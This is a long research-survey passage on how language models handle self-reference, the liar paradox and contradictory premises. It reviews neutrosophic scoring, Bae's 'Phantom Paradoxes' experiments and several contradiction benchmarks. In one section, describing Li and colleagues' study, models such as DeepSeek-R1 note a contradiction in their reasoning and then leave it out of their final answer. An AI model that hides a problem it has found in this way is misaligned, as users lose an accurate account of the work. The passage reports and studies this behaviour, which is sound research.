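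Contradictory assumptions are common in problems that a model has translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. A faulty translation might assume that z² = −1 for every complex number z. Setting z to 0 gives 0 = −1, and from there Lean accepts a proof of anything. A model trained on these proofs could learn to look for errors in the problem statement.

DeepSeek-Prover, a system that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in 2024, includes a step called hypothesis rejection. It keeps the assumptions of each translated problem, replaces the conclusion with "False", and tries to prove the result. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory, and the system drops the problem from its training data. Explosion is useful here because "False" follows from any contradiction, so the prover needs only one target. A failed attempt doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, because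 the contradiction may be too hard to find.

Later systems also search for disproofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove its translated problems. A disproof shows that a problem's conclusion does not follow from its assumptions. It cannot reveal contradictory assumptions, because every conclusion follows from them, so the separate test with "False" is still needed.

Discarding contradictory problems works for training data because one faulty problem among hundreds of thousands has little value, but a hospital can't discard a patient's records because they disagree. The best policy therefore depends more on how much harm it would do to lose the contradictory material, and how soon somebody needs an answer, than on which logic is correct in general.

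### Separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) proposes asking language models for three scores instead of one probability. It uses neutrosophic logic, which Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s. This logic gives a statement degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each between 0 and 1. The three need not add up to 1, so a statement can score high on both truth and falsity, which a single fuzzy truth value cannot express.

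They gave four older GPT models one statement from each of five categories and repeated each request five times, for 100 responses. They call a response "hyper-truth" if its three scores add up to more than 1. This happened in 66% of the responses:

| Statement | Truth (mean) | Indeterminacy (mean) | Falsity (mean) | Sum above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to save an innocent life is right and wrong at once. | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 95% |
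| It will rain in New York tomorrow. | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 70% |
| John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall. | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 60% |
| The number of stars in the universe is even. | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 55% |
| This sentence is false. | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 50% |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache predicted a very high rate for the liar sentence, but it had the lowest. Its average scores were also close to those for the number of stars, which involves ignorance but no conflict. If anything, the models treated the liar sentence as undetermined rather than as both true and false.

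A sum above 1 is a poor sign of conflict. Scores of 0 for truth, 0.6 for indeterminacy and 0.6 for falsity add up to 1.2 without any evidence that the statement is true. The paper also compares the 66% with the wrong chance rate, 50%. Three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to 1 or less only one time in six, so the chance rate is about 83%. The observed 66% is below that rate, and the 84% found in a replication with models from five other companies, which the paper cites as confirmation, is close to it.

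The prompt stated that the scores need not add up to 1 and that a statement can be both partly true and partly false. The comparison prompt required the scores to add up to exactly 1, so it could not have produced the effect. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that their result reflects what the format allows and does not measure the models' internal states. They also acknowledge that testing five statements repeatedly is not the same as testing a hundred.

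They nevertheless suggest changing softmax, the models' last layer, because it makes probabilities add up to 1. But those are the probabilities of the next piece of text, not the probabilities that a statement is true or false. The models in the experiment all had a softmax layer and could still write three numbers that added up to more than 1.

Recording evidence for and against a claim separately is a reasonable idea, and FDE already does this with two yes-or-no labels. Degrees could add useful detail if, for example, high scores for both truth and falsity predicted where experts disagree. The experiment did not test this. It also did not use the scores in any inference, so it provides no evidence about how well neutrosophic logic works for reasoning.

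### None of these systems has a truth predicate

Belnap's computer labels claims as true or false in its own records, but the claims do not refer to those labels. The formal language of Allen and colleagues has names for things such as drugs, but no truth predicate for its own sentences. The rules in a knowledge graph are about people and robots, not about the truth of other rules. Lean can define truth for weaker languages, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all of its own sentences unless it is inconsistent. The neutrosophic experiment included the liar sentence, but only as text for a model to score.

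These systems therefore test whether a program can cope with conflicting data, but they provide no evidence about self-reference. If someone entered the liar sentence into Allen and colleagues' system as a basic claim, the language model might both verify and refute it. The program would then store the value b, just as it does for a disputed claim about Valium, and no rule would connect the liar sentence's truth to what it says.

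Adding a truth predicate would also require changing the logic. In this system, "Every P is Q" is true if, for each x with evidence that it is P, there is also evidence that it is Q. This lets the program apply its rules even to disputed claims, and the logic can handle 92 conflicts about drugs. But it has no consistent value for the sentence Z, "Every true sentence is different from Z", if "Z is true" always has the same value as Z. The only possible exception to Z is Z itself, since nothing is different from itself. If there is evidence for Z, then Z is an exception, so there is no evidence for Z. If there is no evidence for Z, there is no exception, so there is evidence for Z. The value b does not help, because this reading of "every" ignores evidence against a claim. An undefined value does not help either, because the rule skips undefined cases as long as other cases are defined.

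## Experiments on language models with circular truth claims

Unlike the programs in the previous section, a language model can at least accept as input a sentence that refers to its own truth. Researchers have tested models on sentences that describe their own wording, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and the liar sentence. The most informative experiment used groups of statements that look paradoxical but have exactly one solution. The models often called these groups contradictory.

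### Sentences about their own words

An early test used sentences about their own wording rather than their own truth. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 pairs of statements that begin alike and end differently. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" becomes true if you add "is" and false if you add "sentence". The wrong ending is tempting because "sentence" is the penultimate word before you add an ending.

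People judged 89% to 93% of the statements correctly, depending on the measure. GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66% in January 2024, where guessing would give 50%, and most of the other models were close to chance. Thrush and colleagues then removed the self-reference by rewording the statements to describe "the following sentence". Most models still did no better than chance, so much of their difficulty came from tasks such as counting words and letters. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher on the reworded statements on one measure, but the differences on the other measures were too small to be reliable.

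These scores come from models that are long out of date. The test also avoids the difficulty that the liar paradox raises, because anyone can check a sentence's penultimate word without first knowing whether the sentence is true.

### Knights and knaves

Puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, do make truth depend on truth. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) has an example with five people, one of its easier puzzles:

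- Quillan calls Henry a knave.
- Thorsten claims that Eurydice is a knight or Quillan is a knave.
- Victoria denies that Eurydice is a knave.
- Eurydice claims that Victoria is both a knight and a knave.
- Henry claims that he himself or Quillan is a knight.

Eurydice's claim contradicts itself, so she is a knave, and so is Victoria, who vouches for her. If Henry were a knave, Quillan would have told the truth and would be a knight, which would make Henry's claim true. A knave cannot make a true claim, so Henry is a knight and Quillan is a knave. Thorsten's claim is then true, so he is a knight.

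The solution depends on assuming something and deriving a contradiction from it. Kripke's construction starts with no truth values and assigns one only when the values already assigned determine it, so it settles none of the claims in this puzzle. Even Eurydice's claim stays unsettled, because "A and not A" has no value as long as A has none.

Researchers widely use knights-and-knaves puzzles to train and test language models, partly because a program can check the answers. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) represents each person as a variable that is true for a knight and false for a knave, and turns each claim into a constraint on the variables. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses only puzzles with exactly one solution, so the correct answer is never that the puzzle is a paradox.

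A model can give a correct final answer despite poor reasoning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) prints the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a puzzle in which Owen says that Penelope is a knight if and only if she is a knave. Owen's claim can't be true, so he is a knave. The model detected a problem but at one point attributed the claim to Penelope, and its answer still counted as correct.

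The puzzles also cannot show whether circularity causes a model's mistakes. Every speaker talks about some speaker, so every puzzle contains a circle. The harder puzzles also have more speakers or more complicated claims, so a model might fail because of the circle or because it can't keep track of all the speakers and claims.

### Circular systems and their twins

In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) distinguished between these explanations by comparing circular systems of statements with versions that have the same solution but no circularity. A "phantom paradox" is a contradiction that a model reports even though the statements can all be given consistent values.

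The three speakers from the discussion of fuzzy logic, which Bae also uses as an illustration, show how the comparison works. A and B tell the truth and C does not, but no speaker's value can be settled before the others'. The table applies Bae's two methods for removing the circle:

| Speaker | Circular system | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B is true. | TRUE | not A or B; A or not B |
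| B | C is false. | TRUE | B or C; not B or not C |
| C | A is false and B is true. | A is false and B is true. | not C or not A; not C or B; C or A or not B |

To make a grounded twin, Bae put the statements in a random order and replaced each reference to the same statement or a later one with a constant, TRUE or FALSE, matching its value in the solution. With the order A, B, C, the first round of Kripke's construction settles A and B, and the second settles C. The constraint twin has the same solutions as the circular system, but it lists conditions on variables and does not mention truth.

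Bae generated 144 circular systems of four to six statements. The main comparison used the 56 systems that had exactly one solution and a grounded twin that preserved it. Each circular system and its grounded twin also had a second version, worded in terms of registers that are on or off.

The models had to give one of four labels to a particular statement in each system:

- TRUE or FALSE, if the statement has that value in every solution.
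- UNDERDETERMINED, if it is true in some solutions and false in others.
- INCONSISTENT, if there is no solution.

The prompt asked for brief reasoning before the final label. It defined the labels and specified "classical Boolean values, with no third truth value," so "inconsistent" was always wrong for the 56 main systems.

Bae tested Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B and Llama-3.3-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four are open models and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

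### How often the models reported a contradiction

The circular systems drew many more "inconsistent" answers than either kind of twin. These percentages come from Bae's counts for the 56 main systems:

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded twin | "Inconsistent": constraint twin | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded twin | Correct: constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
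| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins. The difference from grounded twins was statistically significant in every model except Llama-3.2-11B, which often labeled the grounded twins inconsistent too. Qwen did best on all three versions, but it also failed to finish more often than any other model, mainly because it reached the answer length limit.

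Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. The constraint twins were even harder for the models than the circular systems, but the most common mistake there was answering "underdetermined". *SATBench* (2025), which turns logical formulas without self-reference into puzzles, also found that models struggle to recognize real contradictions. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly judged about 65% of the benchmark's hard unsolvable puzzles, where guessing would give 50%. According to Bae, models usually get such puzzles wrong by reporting a solution that does not exist, which is the opposite of a phantom paradox.

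Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the difference either. For all four models, the circular systems were more predictable, word by word, than the grounded twins. Bae also renamed the statements in the grounded twins to look for controls about as predictable as the circular systems. The circular systems drew "inconsistent" answers 37.1 percentage points more often than these controls. But in 159 of the 171 cases with a suitable control, the best match was the original grounded twin, so this largely repeats the comparison with the original twins.

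The effect was about as large for on/off registers (32.1 points) as for true/false statements (29.9 points). Bae attributes the errors to truth values that depend on other truth values. The register result suggests that any set of values defined in terms of each other may be enough to cause them, since a register that is on whenever another is off involves no claim about truth.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. The models processed many prompts together, which slightly changes the arithmetic and can change the outcome of a long chain of reasoning. When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time, only 175 produced the same label. The gap between circular systems and grounded twins in this sample was 30.5 points, compared with 27.3 the first time.

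### Real paradoxes and phantom ones

The full set included 36 circular systems with no solution, like the liar sentence, and 108 with at least one. The models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the unsolvable systems and 43% of the solvable ones. Because there were three times as many solvable systems, about two thirds of the "inconsistent" answers on circular systems were wrong.

Bae points out that a test containing only real paradoxes would miss this problem. A model could get a perfect score by answering "paradox" whenever statements refer to each other's truth.

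Rewriting a circular system as constraints made phantom paradoxes rarer, but it did not make the models better at judging consistency. They recognized only 16% of the real paradoxes in that form and solved fewer of the 56 main systems. Bae suggests passing the constraints to a separate solver instead. A solver can easily check a system of six statements, which has only 64 possible assignments, but a model would still have to translate the statements into constraints correctly.

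### Unsettled values

Of the three versions, only the circular systems remain unsettled in Kripke's construction, and the models answered "inconsistent" at such a high rate only for those systems. Bae therefore hypothesizes that the models follow references step by step and treat failure to reach a value as a sign of contradiction. That rule gives the right answer for the liar but the wrong one for the 56 main systems.

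In a different procedure, from the revision theory of truth, we guess whether each statement is true or false, recalculate all the values, and repeat. This can give a value to statements that Kripke's construction leaves without one. For example, "This sentence is true or it is not true" never gets a value in Kripke's construction, which starts from "unknown". In the revision procedure, it becomes true after one round and stays true, whichever value we guess first. Fifteen of the 56 circular systems also reach their solution from every possible guess.

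If the models' verdicts depended on this kind of convergence, the models should rarely have called those fifteen systems inconsistent. Gemma did so 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the other circular systems and 4% for the grounded twins. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 43%, 55% and 8%. The verdicts therefore fit Kripke's construction much better than revision, although Bae did not plan this comparison in advance and fifteen systems are a small sample.

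In the main experiment, every circular system was also unsettled, so the results could reflect circularity alone. Bae tried to separate the two with 64 ordinary English sentences, some of which refer to themselves but still get a value in Kripke's construction. For example, "This sentence is true or snow is white" is true because its second half is true. The models called unsettled sentences inconsistent 23.4 percentage points more often than settled ones with the same classical value.

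Much of that difference may have a simpler cause in the sentences' wording. The gap was 37.5 points for classically false sentences and 9.4 points for true ones. An unsettled sentence that is classically false can look like "This sentence is true and this sentence is false," which can consistently be called false but has contradictory content. A model that reacted to the words "true and false" would produce the same pattern without tracking whether Kripke's construction settles the sentence's value.

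### Readings inside the models

Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' internal states. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the state at each layer is a long list of numbers. For every layer, Bae compared the average state for 64 true statements of arithmetic with the average for 64 false ones, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70". The difference between the averages gives a truth direction, along which true and false statements should separate. Bae used only the layers where this direction worked well at separating true from false arithmetic statements that had not been used to compute it.

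The readings came from the end of the question, before the model wrote any reasoning. In a pair of systems where the correct answer is TRUE for one and FALSE for the other, the reading should be higher for the TRUE one. For grounded twins, it was higher in 69% to 85% of such pairs, depending on the model. For circular systems, it was higher in 44% to 51% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

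This suggests a simple explanation, that a model reports a contradiction when it has not found a truth value. Two of Bae's results count against it:

- The readings for constraint twins were also close to chance, at 52% to 60%, yet the models rarely called them inconsistent.
- In 27 of the 56 grounded twins, the first round of Kripke's construction settles the answer. The other 29 need two to four rounds. The readings were clearly better than for circular systems only in the first group. But the gap in "inconsistent" answers was 31.0 points in both groups.

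The readings did not consistently predict individual mistakes either. The circular systems that Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen labeled inconsistent had weaker readings toward the correct answer than the other circular systems, but those that Gemma labeled inconsistent had stronger readings.

A poor reading does not prove the value is missing. The model might represent it in a form that a direction fitted to arithmetic does not detect, or compute it later while writing its answer. Bae also didn't alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the readings cannot establish what caused the verdicts.

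Several of Bae's other predictions failed. Bae expected the models' internal states to change more in the late layers for circular systems than for grounded twins, but they did not. Attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of a text, was predicted to be more spread out for circular systems, but it was slightly less spread out. Bae also expected constraint twins to resemble grounded twins inside the models, and they did not.

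A classifier that combined fifteen internal measurements distinguished circular systems from their grounded twins almost perfectly within each model. When Bae trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, it worked on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen, but on Gemma it chose the wrong member of the pair almost every time. The differences it had learned did not hold across all the models, so it could not serve as a general detector of circular truth claims.

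### What each logic implies for a circle with one solution

The models' behavior matches only part of Kripke's theory. None of the 56 systems gets truth values in his smallest fixed point, but each has another fixed point in which every statement is true or false. Kripke therefore counts them as ungrounded but not paradoxical, whereas the liar is both ungrounded and paradoxical. The models answer "inconsistent" in both cases, so they do not distinguish paradoxical statements from those that are only ungrounded, as the theory does.

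Plain LP allows every statement in a circular system to have the value "both", but it also allows the classical solution, so it doesn't settle whether a particular statement is only true or only false. Minimally inconsistent LP discards assignments with more contradictions than necessary, which leaves only the classical solution for each of the 56 systems. It still gives the liar the value "both", so a reasoner using it would recognize real paradoxes without mistaking solvable systems for paradoxes.

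Degrees of truth do not automatically help a system tell a real paradox from a solvable circle. Vezerides and Kehagias proved that giving every sentence the value 0.5 is a consistent solution, but that solution assigns the same values in both cases. A program that always chose it would miss the distinction, as the models did.

Bae's experiment can't show which of these logics the models would use if the prompt allowed them. The prompt ruled out a third truth value, and none of the labels meant "both", "neither" or "half true", so a model that treated a statement as a truth-value gap would have had to mislabel it. However, the models often failed to apply the classical definition of consistency they were given.

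### Asking models for the liar's value

A few small tests have offered models more than the classical values. Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, replicated the neutrosophic experiment from the previous section with five models from other companies. Each model scored "This sentence is false" five times:

| Model | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
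| DeepSeek V3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 or 0 | 1 | 0.5 or 0 | alternated |

Claude and DeepSeek gave the liar sentence a truth value of 0.5, the value it has in Łukasiewicz logic. Llama and Mistral treated it as a gap, neither true nor false to any degree. None of the usual answers in the table was a glut in the sense of LP, which would score 1 for both truth and falsity.

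In the original experiment, the older GPT models' falsity scores for the liar sentence varied widely, either between models or between one model's answers. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the largest possible for scores with the same average, so most of them must have been near 0 or near 1. When Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache required the truth, indeterminacy and falsity scores to add up to 1, the average was 0 for truth and 0.9 for indeterminacy.

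Mason's scores are weak evidence about how the models reason because, as in the original experiment, the prompt invited mixed scores and the models didn't have to use them in any inference. A model that gives the liar sentence a truth score of 0.5 might not reason as Łukasiewicz logic requires.

Identical scores can also stand for different judgments. Mistral usually gave 0, 1 and 0 both to the liar and to "The number of stars in the universe is even." Mason then asked the models to list what they could not evaluate. Mistral's list included self-reference for the liar and the impossibility of counting the stars for the other sentence. The lists had less than 10% of their words in common. Mason concludes that the models distinguish paradox from ignorance even when they give both the same scores. They probably do, but the low overlap is poor evidence for it, because the two sentences are about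 different subjects and the lists would differ in any case.

In its *AI Roundtable Debate*, the company Opper tested a version of the liar paradox on six models that were recent in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It asked whether "I am lying", said by a self-described liar, is true, false, both, or meaningless noise. All six chose "meaningless noise". GPT-5.4 wrote that "both" would need a paraconsistent reading that the question did not mention. Gemini associated "both" with fringe logics and objected that it would break standard deductive reasoning, an objection that assumes the principle of explosion.

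Six models in Opper's *This statement is false* all chose "false" when the only options for "This statement is false" were "true" and "false". Four of them had also taken part in the other session, where they could have chosen "false" but did not. Several chose it as the less bad option, arguing that the statement cannot be true and must therefore be false, while acknowledging that calling it false implies that it is true.

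In another session on the same sentence, Claude Opus 4.6 first voted "true". According to Opper's summary, it changed its vote after Gemini presented the logician Arthur Prior's view that every sentence implicitly says that it is true. On this view, the liar sentence says that it is both true and false, which is a contradiction, and calling it false does not make it true. These were single sessions in which the models discussed their answers, so the unanimous votes are not six independent results.

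A model may also answer questions about the liar sentence from memory, since philosophers have written about it for more than two thousand years. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this with a related puzzle, Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The twelve models they tested mostly recognized that such sentences are odd, even in unfamiliar versions. But the models' written reasoning suggested they were recalling facts about the paradox and applying rules, without working out what a speaker would have to believe.

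Bae generated the systems in *Phantom Paradoxes* for the experiment, so models are less likely to have seen them. Training data could still contribute to the errors, because much writing about statements that refer to each other's truth concerns paradoxes, and a model could learn to associate the form with contradiction. Bae did not test this explanation, but notes that models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles might behave differently. Those puzzles always have a solution, so a model trained on them might report a solution even for a real paradox.

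## Experiments on language models with contradictory premises

In Bae's experiment, each of the 56 main circular systems had exactly one classical solution, so each had one correct answer. Contradictory premises have no classical solution, and what follows from them depends on the logic. Researchers who test language models on such premises must therefore decide which response counts as correct, and they have made different choices.

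### Six standards for one question

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave models chains of rules about meaningless names. With X₀ to X₅ standing for the names, and leaving out some irrelevant rules, an item looks like this:

- If X₀ then X₁. If X₁ then X₂. If X₂ then X₃. If X₃ then X₄. If X₄ then X₅.
- X₀ holds.
- X₂ is false.
- Question: Is X₅ true?

The first two rules lead from X₀ to X₂, which the last premise denies. In classical logic, every sentence then follows, including "X₅ is true" and "X₅ is false". Łukasiewicz logic gives the same result, because the premises can never all be fully true. In LP, neither answer follows, because LP lacks modus ponens. If we add to LP a conditional that obeys modus ponens, X₂ is both true and false, and the remaining rules still apply. "X₅ is true" then follows, but "X₅ is false" does not.

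Islam and colleagues count "indeterminate" as correct. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, want a model to stop reasoning when it finds a contradiction and answer "false" to every question. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, count any response that points out the flaw, whatever answer the model then gives. Applied to the question about X₅, the standards give these results:

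| Standard | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Classical or Łukasiewicz logic | both "true" and "false" follow |
| LP | neither follows |
| LP with an "if" that obeys modus ponens | "true" |
| Islam and colleagues | "indeterminate" |
| Bao and colleagues | "false" |
| Li and colleagues | anything that points out the conflict |

A model could follow one of these standards perfectly and score zero on another. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that "indeterminate" is a scoring convention, and that their prompt does not tell models to use it when premises conflict. Under the convention of Bao and colleagues, the correct answer is "false" both when the question is whether Anne is cold and when it is whether Anne is not cold, so "false" can only mean that the model should not accept the claim. Bao and colleagues mention paraconsistent reasoning as an alternative but leave it for future work.

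### A contradiction in the middle of a chain

Islam and colleagues tested sixteen models with downloadable weights, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. None of them is close to the best models of late 2026. On consistent chains, fourteen of the sixteen gave the right answer at least 95% of the time, even when the chain had 128 rules.

The contradictory items were much harder by the benchmark's standard. The premises deny X₂ instead of X₅, so a model has to derive X₂ to find the conflict, and comparing the premises with the question isn't enough. Seven of the models were trained to give short, direct answers. Six of these never answered "indeterminate", and the seventh did so once in 320 attempts. They usually followed the chain and answered "true". The nine models trained to reason step by step answered "indeterminate" between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time.

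The position of the contradictory premise also affected the models' answers. A small DeepSeek model answered "indeterminate" 90% of the time when that premise came last and 55% when it came first, while two larger models did better when it came first. The order of the premises does not affect which conclusions follow in classical logic, LP or Łukasiewicz logic, so none of them can explain this effect.

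A model could notice the contradiction and still score zero. In the other two parts of the benchmark, the correct answer was always "true", so a model that never used the label "indeterminate" would get a perfect score there and zero here. Islam and colleagues say a better test would balance the labels. One way would be to remove a rule from a consistent chain, so that "indeterminate" is also correct in classical logic.

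### Stopping at a contradiction

Bao and colleagues use short stories about people with odd combinations of properties. In one, the only fact is that Anne is green or blue. Everyone who is green is cold, and everyone who is blue is cold, so Anne is cold. Further rules imply that she is rough, young and nice. The contradictory version adds the fact "Anne is not cold or not nice", which changes the correct answer to all four questions about her from "true" to "false".

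Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, got every basic item right but no contradictory item. An item counts as right only if every answer to it is right. For GPT-4o, Bao and colleagues instead counted individual questions. GPT-4o answered "false" to 56.0% of 800 questions about contradictory premises, and Google's Gemma-3-4B did so for 43.9%. These rates are not comparable with the small models' scores of zero on contradictory items.

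The 56.0% is also weak evidence that GPT-4o recognized contradictions. Guessing would give 50%, and "false" was often the expected answer anyway, because the benchmark also uses it for claims that the premises don't support. When Bao and colleagues translated 42 questions about contradictory items for the proof assistant Lean, 30 had the label "false" even before the special rule for contradictions applied.

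In Bao and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-4o was given "if A then B", A and "not B". It often pointed out the inconsistency while checking the premises and then concluded B anyway. They regard this as a failure, which they call "logic inertia", but do not report how often it happened. In LP with a conditional that obeys modus ponens, B does follow, and a reasoner can accept it as long as it also accepts "not B". GPT-4o apparently ignored "not B" once it started deducing.

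Bao and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to check the premises before drawing conclusions. The models learned from worked examples that begin with a check, from pairs of responses in which the better one stops at a contradiction, and from rewards calculated by a program that has the correct labels. Both models scored 100% on new basic and contradictory items. Even a small model can therefore learn to stop at a contradiction, at least in short problems built from one template.

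Some simpler methods had misleadingly high scores on contradictory items, which a model can get by answering "false" too often. Training on more varied examples without the checking step, for example, gave 97.2% on contradictory items but only 52.5% on consistent ones. Even when the policy works as intended, it discards conclusions unrelated to the conflict, much as hypothesis rejection discards a whole problem from a theorem prover's training data.

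### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

Li and colleagues used 1,200 mathematics problems with a flaw. Half of the problems have contradictory premises, and the other half contain a mistake in a worked solution. This is one of the contradictory problems, slightly reworded:

George has 18 pens. Timothy has three times as many as George and also twice as many. Sarah has half as many as Timothy. How many does Sarah have?

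The answer is 27 if Timothy has three times as many pens as George, and 18 if he has twice as many. A model passes if it explains the conflict, even if it then picks one of the numbers. Each model tried every problem twice, once as it stood and once with an added instruction to check the premises for errors. Another model, o3-mini, graded the responses. The table gives the results for eight of the fifteen models, all from 2024 or 2025:

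| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Models reported flawed premises most often when the premises directly contradicted each other. DeepSeek-V3 reported the contradiction in more than 55% of those problems without being told to check. The rates cover only flawed problems, so we can't tell how often the instruction to check also made models report errors in sound ones.

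Some models identified a contradiction while reasoning but did not mention it in their answer. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and the amount Mariah uses is given as both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. Her grandmother uses half a skein. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 went back to the premises several times and wrote "So that contradicts." It then ignored the quarter and answered that they used 364 yards altogether, without mentioning the contradiction. Using the quarter would have given 273 yards.

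In another problem, a group of ten students doubles in number every month, but the text calculates its size after five months using only three doublings. o4-mini's reasoning mentioned a possible "slight mix-up", but its answer used three doublings and did not mention the discrepancy.

Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The gap between o4-mini's two rates, 4.0% and 74.2%, doesn't measure it, because the instruction may have led the model to look for flaws it would otherwise have missed. Output length is another clue, since on the easiest problems o3-mini wrote 3.9 times as much when the problem had a flaw, and o4-mini wrote 2.4 times as much. Something about the flawed problems made them harder to answer, but longer output doesn't show that a model had identified the flaw.

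### Rules with exceptions

Many everyday generalizations allow exceptions, so "Dogs have a tail" does not contradict "Chuck is a dog without a tail." In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested whether models can reason with such generalizations. They gave 28 models from 2024 or earlier yes-or-no questions about 20 patterns of inference, and took the correct answers from the research literature on default reasoning.

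The models were good at letting a specific fact override a generalization. Given that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly, they correctly refused, 87% of the time, to infer that Tweety flies. They did less well when the exception was a different individual. Given that dogs have tails but that one dog, Chuck, has none, we can still infer by default that another dog, David, has a tail, but the models did so only 59% of the time.

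Two generalizations can also conflict. In the standard example, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist. The Claude models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, while the GPT-4 models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 100%.

Asking for an explanation before the answer often reduced accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without one, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. In one example, because a hummingbird called Frank does not drink nectar, Gemini 1.5 Flash did not infer that another hummingbird, Henry, does. Its explanation treated the exception as evidence against the generalization that hummingbirds drink nectar.

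### Explaining a contradiction away

People often respond to a contradiction by looking for an explanation that makes both statements true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if her job includes buying coffee for her coworkers.

Chan and colleagues asked thirteen models for one-sentence explanations that would reconcile two seemingly contradictory statements. The main test used 195 pairs of statements for which "contradiction" was the most common verdict among 100 people and a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, gave the same verdict. An explanation succeeded if the judge model then judged that it did not contradict the first statement and that the second statement followed from the two together. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 62.6%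 of cases when it reasoned first and 62.1% when it did not. After adjusting for the model and for how many people saw a contradiction, each doubling of output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 104 explanations by hand. They agreed with each other on 79, and the judge model's verdict matched theirs on 82% of those, so the scores are approximate.

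These results concern interpretation more than logic. In classical logic, adding a sentence to a contradictory set never makes the set consistent. If an explanation reconciles two statements, either they did not contradict each other or the explanation changed what one of them means. Chan and colleagues told the models to reconcile the statements, so the experiment shows that models can do so but not how often they do so unprompted. A model that reconciles statements unprompted can avoid absurd conclusions without using a paraconsistent logic.

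### What each logic predicts

We can tell which logic a model's behavior fits only by testing the model on inferences where the logics disagree. The table shows whether the conclusion follows from each set of premises. "Minimally inconsistent LP" is the version of LP that assumes consistency wherever the premises allow it.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Classical and Łukasiewicz | LP | Minimally inconsistent LP |
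|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conclusion | A; not A | B | yes | no | no |
| Disjunctive syllogism | A; not A; A or B | B | yes | no | no |
| Modus ponens | A; not A; if A then B | B | yes | no | no |
| Conclusion untouched by the conflict | A; not A; C; if C then D | D | yes | no | yes |

If we add a conditional to LP that obeys modus ponens, its answer changes to "yes" in the last two rows.

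The Łukasiewicz answers assume that each premise is asserted as fully true. If A is only half true, so is "not A", and the predictions change. If the other premises are still fully true, B can be completely false in the first row but must be at least half true in the next two, and D is fully true in the last row. The five studies can't test this version because none of them let models answer in degrees of truth.

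None of the studies asked for a completely unrelated conclusion, such as whether 1 = 0 follows from a contradiction about yarn. But some of their results still count against explosion as a description of the models. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested strict rules, such as "All dogs have a tail", and asked whether a conclusion "deductively" follows. These are the average results for questions about whether David has a tail:

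| Premises | Classical and Łukasiewicz | Minimally inconsistent LP | Models answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs have a tail. David is a dog. | yes | yes | 75% |
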